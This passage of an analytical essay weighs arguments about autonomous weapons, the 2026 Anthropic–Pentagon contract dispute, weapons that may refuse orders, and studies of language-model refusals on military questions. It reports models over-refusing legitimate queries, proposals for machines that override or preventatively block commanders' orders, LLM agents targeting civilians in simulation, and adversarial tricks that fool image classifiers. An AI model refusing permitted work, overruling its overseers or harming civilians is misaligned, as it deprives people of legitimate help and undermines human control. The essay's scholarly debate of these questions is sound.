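Heller replies that this picture of war is romantic and out of date because it assumes that most killing happens face to face. An artillery crew that shells a map reference usually knows nothing about the individuals there. If killing without individual consideration violates dignity, then so does firing howitzers, which armies have used for centuries. A defender of Heyns could accept that conclusion, or could answer that the crew has at least considered this place at this moment, while a munition released for six hours may strike people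 whom nobody had in mind. The second answer is better, but it makes the difference one of degree, so a weapon that searches one trench for ten minutes would be close to artillery.

The dignity argument is also harder to accept when a machine would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Suppose soldiers clearing a village would kill ten civilians by mistake and a machine would kill two. Insisting on soldiers would protect the dignity of everyone they shoot at, but eight more villagers would die. It is hard to believe that dignity always outweighs those lives, so the argument does not justify an absolute ban. It still gives a reason, of disputed weight, against letting weapons select people as targets, but it does not apply to shooting down a missile because a missile has no dignity.

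### Judgment in close combat

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay published in October 2026 by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a friendly-fire incident in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking it and closing in. His snipers, watching through powerful scopes, reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

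Ramos still wants a person to decide whether to fire. He argues that choosing a target in close combat depends on inferring people's intentions from context. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Software assigns probabilities to such a scene by comparing it with patterns it has learned. Ramos argues that this is not judgment, and that more data or computing power would not make it so. He concludes that weapons should not choose to fire in ground combat at close range. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less ambiguity.

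Ramos's own story could be used to argue against him, since he ordered fire on the wrong position despite having experience, elite soldiers, air support and working radios. But the story doesn't show that a machine would have done better. Every input he had pointed in the same direction, so software with the same inputs would probably have fired too. He says a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped. It would have informed his order without replacing it.

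Ramos's claim that software computes and does not judge may mean that software lacks understanding. That may be true, yet a weapon without understanding could still pick fewer wrong targets than an exhausted platoon. The claim may instead mean that software will always make more mistakes than soldiers in a crowded street. Tests can check that prediction, and the result may change from one year to the next. On either reading, Ramos has not shown a permanent limit on what software can do. His argument does put the burden of proof on the army. Before an army lets a weapon choose targets among civilians, it should show that the weapon can tell civilians from fighters at least as well as its soldiers can, including when the enemy is trying to deceive the weapon.

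A person who gives the final order may also contribute less judgment than Ramos hopes. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) examines software agents that could combine battlefield data from many sources. These agents are built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one example, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent decides which cameras to check, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when to stop looking, so it has done most of the interpreting before the commander receives an answer. Davidovic argues that human judgment becomes ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where such agents work, and that militaries cannot justify using some of them in lethal operations under present or foreseeable conditions.

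She acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have developed such systems. If she is right, the problem of context also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. Ramos wants machines to inform the officer, but Davidovic's example shows that the information they provide can determine the officer's choice. Officers have always depended on scouts and analysts, but they can ask a scout exactly what he saw. How much an officer could learn by questioning an agent would depend on whether its explanations match what it did with the data.

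### Schmitt's reply to the critics

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It predicted that these weapons could not follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. Within months, Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing two parts of the law. One part makes certain weapons unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, even when an army uses them only against enemy troops. The other part governs how people use lawful weapons, and a soldier who murders a civilian with a rifle breaks it.

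Schmitt starts from the premise that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it breaks the first set of rules. He accepts that some conceivable autonomous weapons would break them, but denies that all must. He adds that some might harm fewer civilians than current weapons do, and that a ban would give up this benefit on the basis of speculation. He concludes that lawyers should judge each weapon and each use separately.

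This is persuasive as a reading of existing law. But Human Rights Watch was also asking for new law, and states can ban a weapon that has lawful uses if they expect too many people to use it unlawfully. They did so with anti-personnel mines in 1997, although an army could lay such mines in a fenced field far from any village. Schmitt also called the ban premature because no such weapons had "left the drawing board", but that argument is weaker now. Ten years later, Heller wrote that armed forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode for attack in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides had used them in Ukraine. He added that it was unclear whether the drones in Ukraine had ever operated without human supervision.

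Schmitt's argument succeeds against a ban on all autonomous weapons. It is weaker against the ICRC's narrower proposal to ban those that target people, because that proposal would still allow most of the uses that make autonomy look harmless, such as defending a ship against missiles. The claim that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths also remains hypothetical until somebody measures how many people the weapons would spare.

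### Heller's idealised human

Heller mainly objects that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger in check and does exactly what he has decided to do. He argues that the fair comparison is with real soldiers, and cites decades of psychological research on how biases, bodily limits and negative emotions distort people's decisions, especially in danger and uncertainty. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a related claim about soldiers' conduct. Heller reasons that soldiers decide badly under fire while sensors and AI improve quickly, so he considers it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons follow humanitarian law better than people ever will.

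The charge is correct as a point about method. A critic who lists the ways a machine might confuse a farmer with a fighter has to ask how often soldiers do the same. But the prediction needs evidence about machines, which evidence about people can't supply. Critics can also reply that it is just as easy to idealise the machine. A fair test would include dirty lenses, jammed radio links, software written to a deadline and an enemy who has studied the weapon's target profile. Human error would also remain, since people choose the data the weapon learns from and the area where it searches for targets.

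Heller also rejects the argument that a weapon must be able to feel compassion. He writes that humanitarian law does not require compassion, and that the benefits of compassion in combat are smaller than the harm done by stress and anger. Even if he is right about the law, it permits a soldier to spare a lawful target, and some people value that freedom.

### Speed

The argument from speed is the simplest one in favour of letting weapons fire:

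1. Some attacks arrive so fast that no person can identify the threat and approve a shot in time.
2. Defenders may use force to stop such attacks.
3. Only a weapon that fires without waiting for approval can stop them.
4. So a weapon may choose to fire at them.

Armed forces accepted this conclusion long ago. Schmitt mentions Aegis on American ships and Patriot on land, which defend against missile attacks at short notice under human supervision.

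A critic can reply that a person still has time to decide beforehand. A captain who expects an attack can check that no airliners are near, switch the guns to automatic and leave an operator ready to stop them. These precautions make the weapon safer, but they do not refute the argument, because the weapon still selects what to shoot at. The operator may also have too little time to stop a mistaken shot when an attack is too fast for a person to approve each one. If the radar mistakes an airliner for a missile, the operator may have only a few seconds to notice, so the weapon has to be reliable when people are least able to correct it.

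The argument from speed applies to defending people or equipment against fast incoming objects where little else looks like the threat. It doesn't apply to a drone that searches a town for fighters. Soldiers in a town do sometimes have to shoot within a second, but an army can often wait, watch a building for longer or send someone else. Speed can also come to matter in more cases, because attackers who build faster weapons leave defenders less time to involve a person.

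### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A contract dispute in 2026 tested several of these arguments. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

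Anthropic gave reliability as its reason in a statement published on February 26, 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk, so the company would not knowingly supply them for that purpose. He also wrote that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the critical judgment that trained troops show every day. This resembles Ramos's argument, but Amodei limited his to "today" and called for safeguards that did not yet exist. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to help make them more reliable, an offer that Heyns's objection would have ruled out.

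Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon and argued mostly from the need for speed. In a podcast interview in March, he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States only 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might be unable to tell with the naked eye what to shoot at. An autonomous defence would carry little risk, he argued, because it would operate in space against an incoming missile. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes a second example, in which he asked "who could oppose" a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

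The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded to the missile example. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that the company was willing to consider an exception but wanted him to call each time he needed one. Anthropic has called this account "patently false". According to NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, a company spokesperson said that every version of the contract language it proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Michael said in a court declaration that the demand for a call was made at a meeting on December 4, 2025. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions other than its terms of use.

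The two sides agreed in principle on missile defence, whatever was said in the room. Michael himself recalled that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and a swarm of drones. He objected that he could not list every exception in advance, since he could not predict what the military might use AI for over the next twenty years. In an email to Amodei, quoted by The Next Web (2026), he also wrote that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive".

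That email weakens his use of the missile example. The argument from speed works for an interceptor because of conditions that an offensive weapon usually lacks, such as an approaching object and a nearly empty background. If the Pentagon will not distinguish between the two kinds of weapon, the case for letting an interceptor fire by itself does little to justify the other uses it wanted permission for. Michael's argument about authority is better. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and has its own legal reviews, and he thought its own rules should set the limits, not a supplier's contract. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He could still decline to sell a product for a task at which he expected it to fail, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

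Dorsey, Schwarz and three other scholars of law and ethics questioned both positions during the talks, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*. They asked who gets to interpret the law when a contract allows "any lawful use". They also described Anthropic's ethical limits as quite minimal, because the limits might still allow the company's models to help select targets for weapons that a person fires. Davidovic's argument applies to that use in particular.

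On February 24, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael.

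Anthropic could not have stopped a strike remotely. The district court found it undisputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The limits existed only in the contract. Michael feared that the company might instead build a refusal into the software. He told Pirate Wires, speaking of the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw its software or add a guardrail that prevented an operation. Anthropic denied this too.

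Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, the district court in California set aside one designation and held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority reasoned that the company shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that its motives do not matter under the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.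 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

Neither ruling decided whether present AI is reliable enough to choose targets. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not yet ruled on that request on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the appeals court's decision leaves the second designation in force.

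### If machines become more accurate than people

If fair tests showed that an autonomous weapon hit the wrong target half as often as trained soldiers and also missed fewer real threats, Anthropic's objection would lose its main support, as the company's own wording implies. Amodei wrote in February 2026 about the systems of that time, so his claim about reliability needs checking again with each generation of models. He could still demand oversight and safeguards for a reliable weapon, but once those were in place, the demand would no longer be a reason to keep the weapon out of use.

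The argument from context would mostly fail too. Ramos could still say, with some justification, that tests never reproduce a real battle, because an enemy learns. Soldiers err more or less independently, whereas a thousand copies of the same weapon share the same flaws. An enemy who discovered that a certain pattern of cloth made the software classify a truck as a tank could exploit it everywhere on the same day. A better average in testing is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and an army would have to know how bad the worst day could be. But Ramos would then be demanding more evidence about errors, and a weapon could in principle meet that demand.

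Schmitt's case for keeping the weapons available would become stronger, since the lives that might be lost under a ban would no longer be hypothetical. Heller's case would also become stronger, because the tests would supply the evidence about machines that his prediction lacks. The argument from speed doesn't depend on such superiority. It requires only that the weapon be reliable enough when the alternative is to let the missile through. Greater accuracy could extend this argument to more cluttered surroundings, such as the airspace over a city.

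Responsibility would still matter, though in fewer cases. The relatives of someone killed by mistake are owed an explanation and a person who will answer for the death, however well the weapon does on average. High accuracy might even make blame harder to assign, since a commander who trusted a weapon with an excellent record would have acted reasonably. States could accept liability for every mistaken engagement, whoever was at fault. That would compensate the relatives, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone we could fairly blame.

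Greater accuracy does not weaken the dignity argument, which never depended on machines making mistakes. Heyns wrote that a machine falls short "even if it may be more accurate than humans". If the machine is only slightly better than soldiers, a state could keep people in charge with few additional deaths. But if it is much better, the state would have to tell civilians that some of them will die so that a human makes each decision to kill.

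One objection becomes stronger as the weapons improve. If machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die, so democratic governments may find it easier to go to war. Heller considers this the most persuasive case against autonomous weapons, and thinks its proponents understate it. Precise weapons would also kill fewer civilians, which removes another reason for governments to hesitate. He points out that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. Still, a weapon that did better than soldiers in every engagement could increase total deaths if it led to enough additional wars.

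## Arguments over whether a weapon may refuse to fire

A weapon that refuses to fire kills nobody, so objections based on dignity and on responsibility for killing barely apply to it. But people may die because it refused, such as soldiers the shot would have protected. Critics also ask what right a machine has to overrule an officer.

Whether a weapon may refuse to fire depends largely on why it refuses. A gunner who sees a red cross on a roof and stops is obeying a prohibition, since the law forbids attacks on hospitals that nobody is using to fight. A soldier who spares someone is declining to make an attack that the law allows. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) retells an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot,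 partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Engineers can try to program a prohibition because treaties already describe what nobody may attack, but no treaty describes Orwell's reason for sparing the man.

### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a weapon that obeys a few prohibitions and otherwise carries out its orders. They call the idea "minimally-just AI". It works roughly as follows:

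1. People choose a target and send its details to the weapon, which does not search for targets itself.
2. The weapon's sensors examine the area that the strike would affect.
3. Software checks that area for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals and religious sites, and signs of surrender.
4. If the software finds something protected that the people who chose the target did not expect, the weapon disobeys the order and follows a fail-safe instruction, such as aborting the strike.
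5. The system logs the event so that people can review it later.

People still choose the target, because the weapon may hold fire only for an unexpected object. If planners know that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition depot, they can account for the symbol when they plan the strike, and the weapon will not stop for it. If they did not know about the symbol, the weapon has detected something that might have changed their decision.

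A weapon that can only refuse to fire cannot start an attack or pick a new target. It is similar in this way to the sensors that keep a nuclear warhead from exploding outside its intended use. If its software fails to detect a real hospital, the strike goes ahead as it would have with an ordinary missile. A false alarm stops a strike that would otherwise have gone ahead.

Galliott and Scholz believe that armed forces have a moral duty to build these weapons with existing technology. They give the examples of a missile that strikes a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that strikes a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. Whoever ordered the bombing may not have known about the train, but a camera in the bomb could have seen it. A passenger train carries no protective emblem, however, so the bomb would need a longer list of things to avoid. Longer lists are harder to apply.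 A red cross is a simple shape, painted to be visible from far away, whereas a wounded soldier lying still can look like a sniper. Galliott and Scholz accept that some items are harder to recognise than others. *AI in Weapons*, an earlier version of their paper, includes fighters who are out of action in the list, but only "potentially".

Galliott and Scholz also suggest that the ability to recognise protected objects could become a recommended standard in legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and an official commentary extends this to modified weapons. Adding the software to an old missile would therefore require a review.

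### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted software to check every attack before an autonomous robot carried it out. His prototype, the "ethical governor", runs inside the robot. As Galliott and Scholz describe it, another part of the robot's software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which Arkin expressed in formal logic. The robot may act only if the proposal passes this check.

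The two designs would treat a truck parked beside a market differently. A minimally-just missile would check for emblems and people surrendering, find neither, and strike. An ethical governor would also have to judge proportionality by estimating how many people are at the market, how many of them the blast would kill, and the military value of destroying the truck. A camera can help with the number of people, but the truck's value depends on the commander's plans, which the robot's sensors cannot detect.

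Schieman argues in the journal *Existenz* that it is hard to build machines that follow laws because the rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them takes reasoning about the whole situation. For example, the same ten deaths may be "excessive" harm in a raid on a fuel store but not in an attack on a headquarters.

Galliott and Scholz regard the more ambitious design as optional and perhaps unethical, since complicated software has more ways to make fatal mistakes when its rules conflict. They are right that engineers can test a short list more thoroughly. But most civilians in a war display no emblem, so a weapon that recognises only emblems, listed places and surrender will not protect the people at the market.

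### Whether the law requires machines to refuse

Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that future commanders will have to use machines that question their orders, and will have to respect those machines' refusals. They start from the attacker's duty to take every feasible precaution. If a machine could catch an unlawful order before anyone carried it out, they argue, using it would be a feasible precaution.

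Some writers compare the machine with a soldier, who must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. States define that duty differently. Canadian doctrine describes a manifestly unlawful act as one that would shock the conscience of every reasonable person. German soldiers may also refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO computer project because it might support the war in Iraq, which he thought unlawful. An American lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he also thought the war unlawful. The courts rejected his argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge.

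Grimal and Pollard infer that soldiers can rarely be sure anyone will support a refusal. Many will hesitate to refuse because they fear a court martial or being thought cowards. A machine has no career or reputation to protect, so it could refuse where a frightened soldier would obey.

They propose a test that the machine applies to each order:

- It checks that the order is authentic.
- It checks that the target is a military objective, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and that the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
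- It compares the order with treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person who gave it is acting out of revenge or self-preservation.
- It then lets the order proceed or refuses it, and repeats the checks for as long as the attack continues.

The refusal can vary in strength. In a "passive" refusal, the machine reports its findings to the person and allows a similar order. In an "active" refusal, it rejects the order at once but will still accept similar ones. In a "preventative" refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

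The argument is weakest where it moves from a duty to use the machine to a duty to obey it. A commander can have a duty to listen to a warning without having a duty to follow it. Grimal and Pollard write that the machine should operate like a military lawyer, but military lawyers advise commanders, who then decide. The comparison supports a passive refusal but not a preventative one. Grimal and Pollard also want the machine to reject even a lawful order if it detects a human flaw, such as revenge, behind it. This is doubtful because an officer who hates the enemy may still order a strike that the troops badly need.

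*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the rule of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. If so, the law may not require weapons to judge anything, and a commander who has made sure that an area contains no civilians may lawfully fire a missile that cannot recognise them. This leaves Grimal and Pollard with a narrower claim, about attacks in which the commander cannot be sure that civilians are absent and a reliable machine could check.

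Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, objects that preventing people from breaking the law differs from enabling them to comply with it. If a weapon blocks an officer's unlawful strike, the officer has not chosen to obey. He calls this outcome "some third thing", neither compliance nor violation, and thinks the problem gets worse as designers tie refusals more closely to legal rules. This is a poor reason to let the strike go ahead, because the people at the target survive whether the officer obeys the law or the weapon refuses to fire. It is a better reason to keep a log, so that a court can see what the officer tried to do.

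### The freedom to spare

Shany and Shereshevsky assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons will follow the law better than soldiers do. They worry about how a perfectly lawful weapon would behave. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy soldiers but never require them, so a soldier who could lawfully fire may always decline. An autonomous weapon that attacked whatever the law allows would remove that possibility. Every lawful target could then face the full extent of permitted force all the time, and a soldier under attack would lose the hope that the enemy might relent.

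Heyns had made a similar point about the moments when a soldier thinks "It's lawful, but it's awful". Heller replies to such appeals to compassion that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed mercy must also count those who deliberately killed civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this reply by basing their argument on a person's ability to choose otherwise, whether out of compassion, moral conviction or whim.

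If whim is enough, engineers could supply it with a random number generator that spared one lawful target in ten. The outcome would stay open until the last moment, and enemy soldiers would have some reason to hope. Yet hardly anyone would think this preserved what was valuable in Orwell's decision to hold fire, which he made because he noticed something about the man in front of him. If the value lies in responding to such reasons, Heller's reply becomes relevant again, since a soldier who can act on pity can also act on hatred.

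Programmers can already give a robot permission to refuse an instruction. Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* describes a robot with a general rule that if an instructed action could cause harm, the robot is "allowed to not perform it". Like a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy, the rule permits refusal without requiring it. Another part of the program, which people must write or train, has to determine when the robot should refuse.

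A commander could order the weapon to spare anyone who is unarmed, bathing or running away. As Grimal and Pollard point out, rules of engagement often restrict force more than the law does, so a weapon need not attack everyone the law allows it to attack. Such an order would protect every man in the position of Orwell's runner, including those whom a less sympathetic soldier might have shot. However, it would cover only the situations someone had foreseen, and the enemy could exploit it by sending messengers out half-dressed.

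Engineers might instead train a weapon to imitate soldiers' restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to do it. They warn that the weapon might also learn to imitate fear and revenge, and point out that its mercy would still follow a program. They also accept that autonomous weapons could save so many lives that the freedom to spare people would no longer be enough reason to reject them.

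It is hard to know how large that saving would have to be, because the evidence for sparing consists of stories about five soldiers, which Shany and Shereshevsky take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. The stories show that soldiers sometimes let a lawful target go, but not how often.

### The objection from command

*Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cherry, 2020) quotes the Pentagon's definition of command and control as the authority and direction that "a properly designated commander" exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. A weapon that may refuse to fire threatens the commander's authority and direction.

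One objection is that refusals would make attacks harder to plan. Suppose a missile is supposed to destroy a machine gun just before an infantry company has to cross open ground. If the missile may turn back for unforeseeable reasons, the commander has to keep a second missile ready or delay the attack. Commanders already plan for duds, but these occur more or less at random, while refusals would cluster in towns and near hospitals, where the commander may have the fewest alternatives. Grimal and Pollard themselves raise the concern that refusing machines could increase "friction", Clausewitz's term for the way things go wrong in war.

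The company may also lose soldiers if the missile refuses, because it could be halfway across the open ground when the missile turns back. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, made a version of this argument on television in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk* quotes his warning that a firm's policy preferences could leave American troops with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, take a similar position on software that answers soldiers' questions. They write that an AI model asked a legitimate question by a soldier "must not refuse to answer". They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models, so they have a commercial interest in the matter.

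Another objection is that a weapon that can refuse to fire undermines military authority. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, explains that military orders must carry moral and legal weight because of the nature of military operations. When a rule in a weapon's software overrides the order of the officer using it, the engineer who wrote the rule years earlier in effect overrules someone who can see the battle. Michael objects to this most strongly when the rule comes from a private company with what he called "a different policy preference that is baked into the model".

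Part of the objection disappears when the refusal is correct, because no commander is entitled to plan on bombing a working hospital. The serious harm comes from mistaken refusals, which even a weapon that identifies everything correctly can make. A minimally-just missile might turn back from a rocket launcher because an ambulance drove past, even though the launcher was about to fire on a city. The law might well have permitted that strike, since proportionality allows some incidental harm, but the missile's short list of prohibitions allows none.

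Grimal and Pollard answer the worry about friction by giving each check to a separate subsystem with only one task. They expect this design to remove more human error than it adds in machine error, and compare it with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistakes. They also acknowledge that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019, so the comparison also supports their critics' case. Separate subsystems are easier to test, but each check an order has to pass is another chance for a false alarm.

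Their passive refusal partly addresses the danger to troops, because an officer who has more information can repeat the order and the weapon will comply. That works for a strike that staff planned the day before. It fails when the missile is three seconds from impact or jamming has cut the radio link, so for those situations someone must decide beforehand whether the weapon should strike or abort when in doubt.

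Galliott and Scholz have the better reply on authority. Their prohibitions come from the law of war, and the state reviews the software before its forces use it. If an officer's missile turns away from a red cross, it does so under a rule that the officer's own government has accepted. This reply would not justify a supplier's private policy or a check on the officer's motives.

### Faked protection

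An enemy who knew that missiles turn away from red crosses could paint one on a tank. Galliott and Scholz point out that this is perfidy under Article 37 of the 1977 protocol, but they accept that many fighters ignore the law. They add that military staff could compare the emblems they observe with the Red Cross's information about its real sites, and that an emblem in the wrong place would indicate a probable military position.

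Once planners know about the fake red cross, it is no longer unexpected, so the next missile will ignore it. But the first missile will still turn back, and a mobile launcher may need only those few minutes to escape. Widespread faking would also endanger real hospitals, because planners would start programming their weapons to disregard red crosses.

Somebody could also deceive the recognition software directly. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers put markings that resembled ordinary wear on stop signs, and an image classifier labelled all of them as 45-mph speed signs. The same trick might hide a real red cross from a missile, or make the missile detect one where a person would see nothing. A different team reported no such errors with software that first located the sign in the scene and then classified it. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine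 a disguise that works at every angle, distance and light level, though they ask for more research. The experiments date from 2017 and 2018, so they are weak evidence about 2026 software or current methods of fooling it.

Galliott and Scholz would publish the code and training images so that people around the world could test and improve them, but this would also help an enemy look for weaknesses. An army deciding whether to adopt the idea should worry more about fake emblems than hidden ones, because a fake emblem can protect a launcher that an ordinary missile would have destroyed. Hiding a hospital's emblem only makes the missile act as it would have without the software.

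### A weapon's veto, a model's refusal and a supplier's terms

Michael conflates several kinds of refusal in complaining about ineffective weapons. A weapon's veto stops a particular shot because of what sensors detect near the target. The armed forces can test this veto on a range and set its sensitivity.

Developers train language models to refuse some requests. When a model refuses a typed request, it withholds an answer, but a soldier can still fire. The refusal would work as a veto only if the armed forces connected the model to a weapon and made firing depend on its output.

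A supplier's contract terms, like those in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, forbid whole categories of use but cannot stop a shot during a battle. According to MacCleery's *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* (2026), the Trump administration proposed guidelines in March 2026 that would require AI companies to give up such restrictions to work with the federal government. Removing the restrictions from a contract would not by itself change what a model has learned to refuse.

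### What language models refuse

Two groups measured trained refusals on military questions in 2026 and obtained very different results. FitzGerald and colleagues put 221 questions to 31 public models, which refused between 25.8% and 98.2% of them. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, put 519 questions to 21 models, and none refused more than 1.7%. Some models took both tests:

| Model | Refusals in FitzGerald and colleagues | Refusals in Johns and colleagues |
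|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 1.3% |

The difference must come mostly from the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted questions that models were likely to refuse, and asked US Army veterans to write realistic, common queries that an AI model might consider unsafe. The models had to answer in their own words. Johns and colleagues turned sentences from American military rules into multiple-choice questions, so the models only had to pick a letter. They also reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violent content. In one question, the model has to choose which of three statements describes the legal limit on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians.

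Neither figure measures how often a soldier would encounter a refusal in an ordinary week. The veterans' questions overstate the problem because of how the researchers chose them, and the multiple-choice questions probably understate it. Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals matter, because they tend to involve subjects with serious consequences. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model declined some questions about weapons control status, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". A crew that needed to know what "weapons tight" permits would have to proceed without the model's help.

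Other tests suggest that trained refusals depend more on a request's wording and topic than on its legality. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, but the violations were obvious. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that when researchers at Vals AI simply asked commercial models to identify military targets, about half did so.

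Models also refuse requests that deserve an answer. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. In most cases the models engaged with the reasons against the rule, but this did not reliably lead them to help. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found no connection between how often a model refused and how well it followed the law when it responded. The closed commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. The best model scored 92.0% for legal compliance, and a very small one scored 31.0%.

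A model that refuses to advise on an attack on civilians may still choose one itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models as agents in a simulated conflict. Every model targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Newer models may do better, but a model trained to refuse improper requests may never receive one if it selects its own targets. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate checker that compares a model's output with military doctrine and passes doubtful cases to a person. A weapon's checker would also have to examine the target itself, as the minimally-just missile does.

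## Calculating the errors of people and machines together

When a checker passes doubtful cases to a person, both examine the same target, and either can be wrong. The number of wrong and missed engagements depends on how accurate each is, which of them can fire or veto, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Simple arithmetic can show how much each factor matters.

### Overlapping evidence and a threshold

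Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding whether something is there when the evidence is ambiguous. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it. Suppose software scores every object near an airfield on how much it resembles a missile. Missiles usually score high and airliners low, but a slow missile may score lower than an airliner in a steep descent. The same score can come from either category, so nobody can sort every object correctly by its score, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*.

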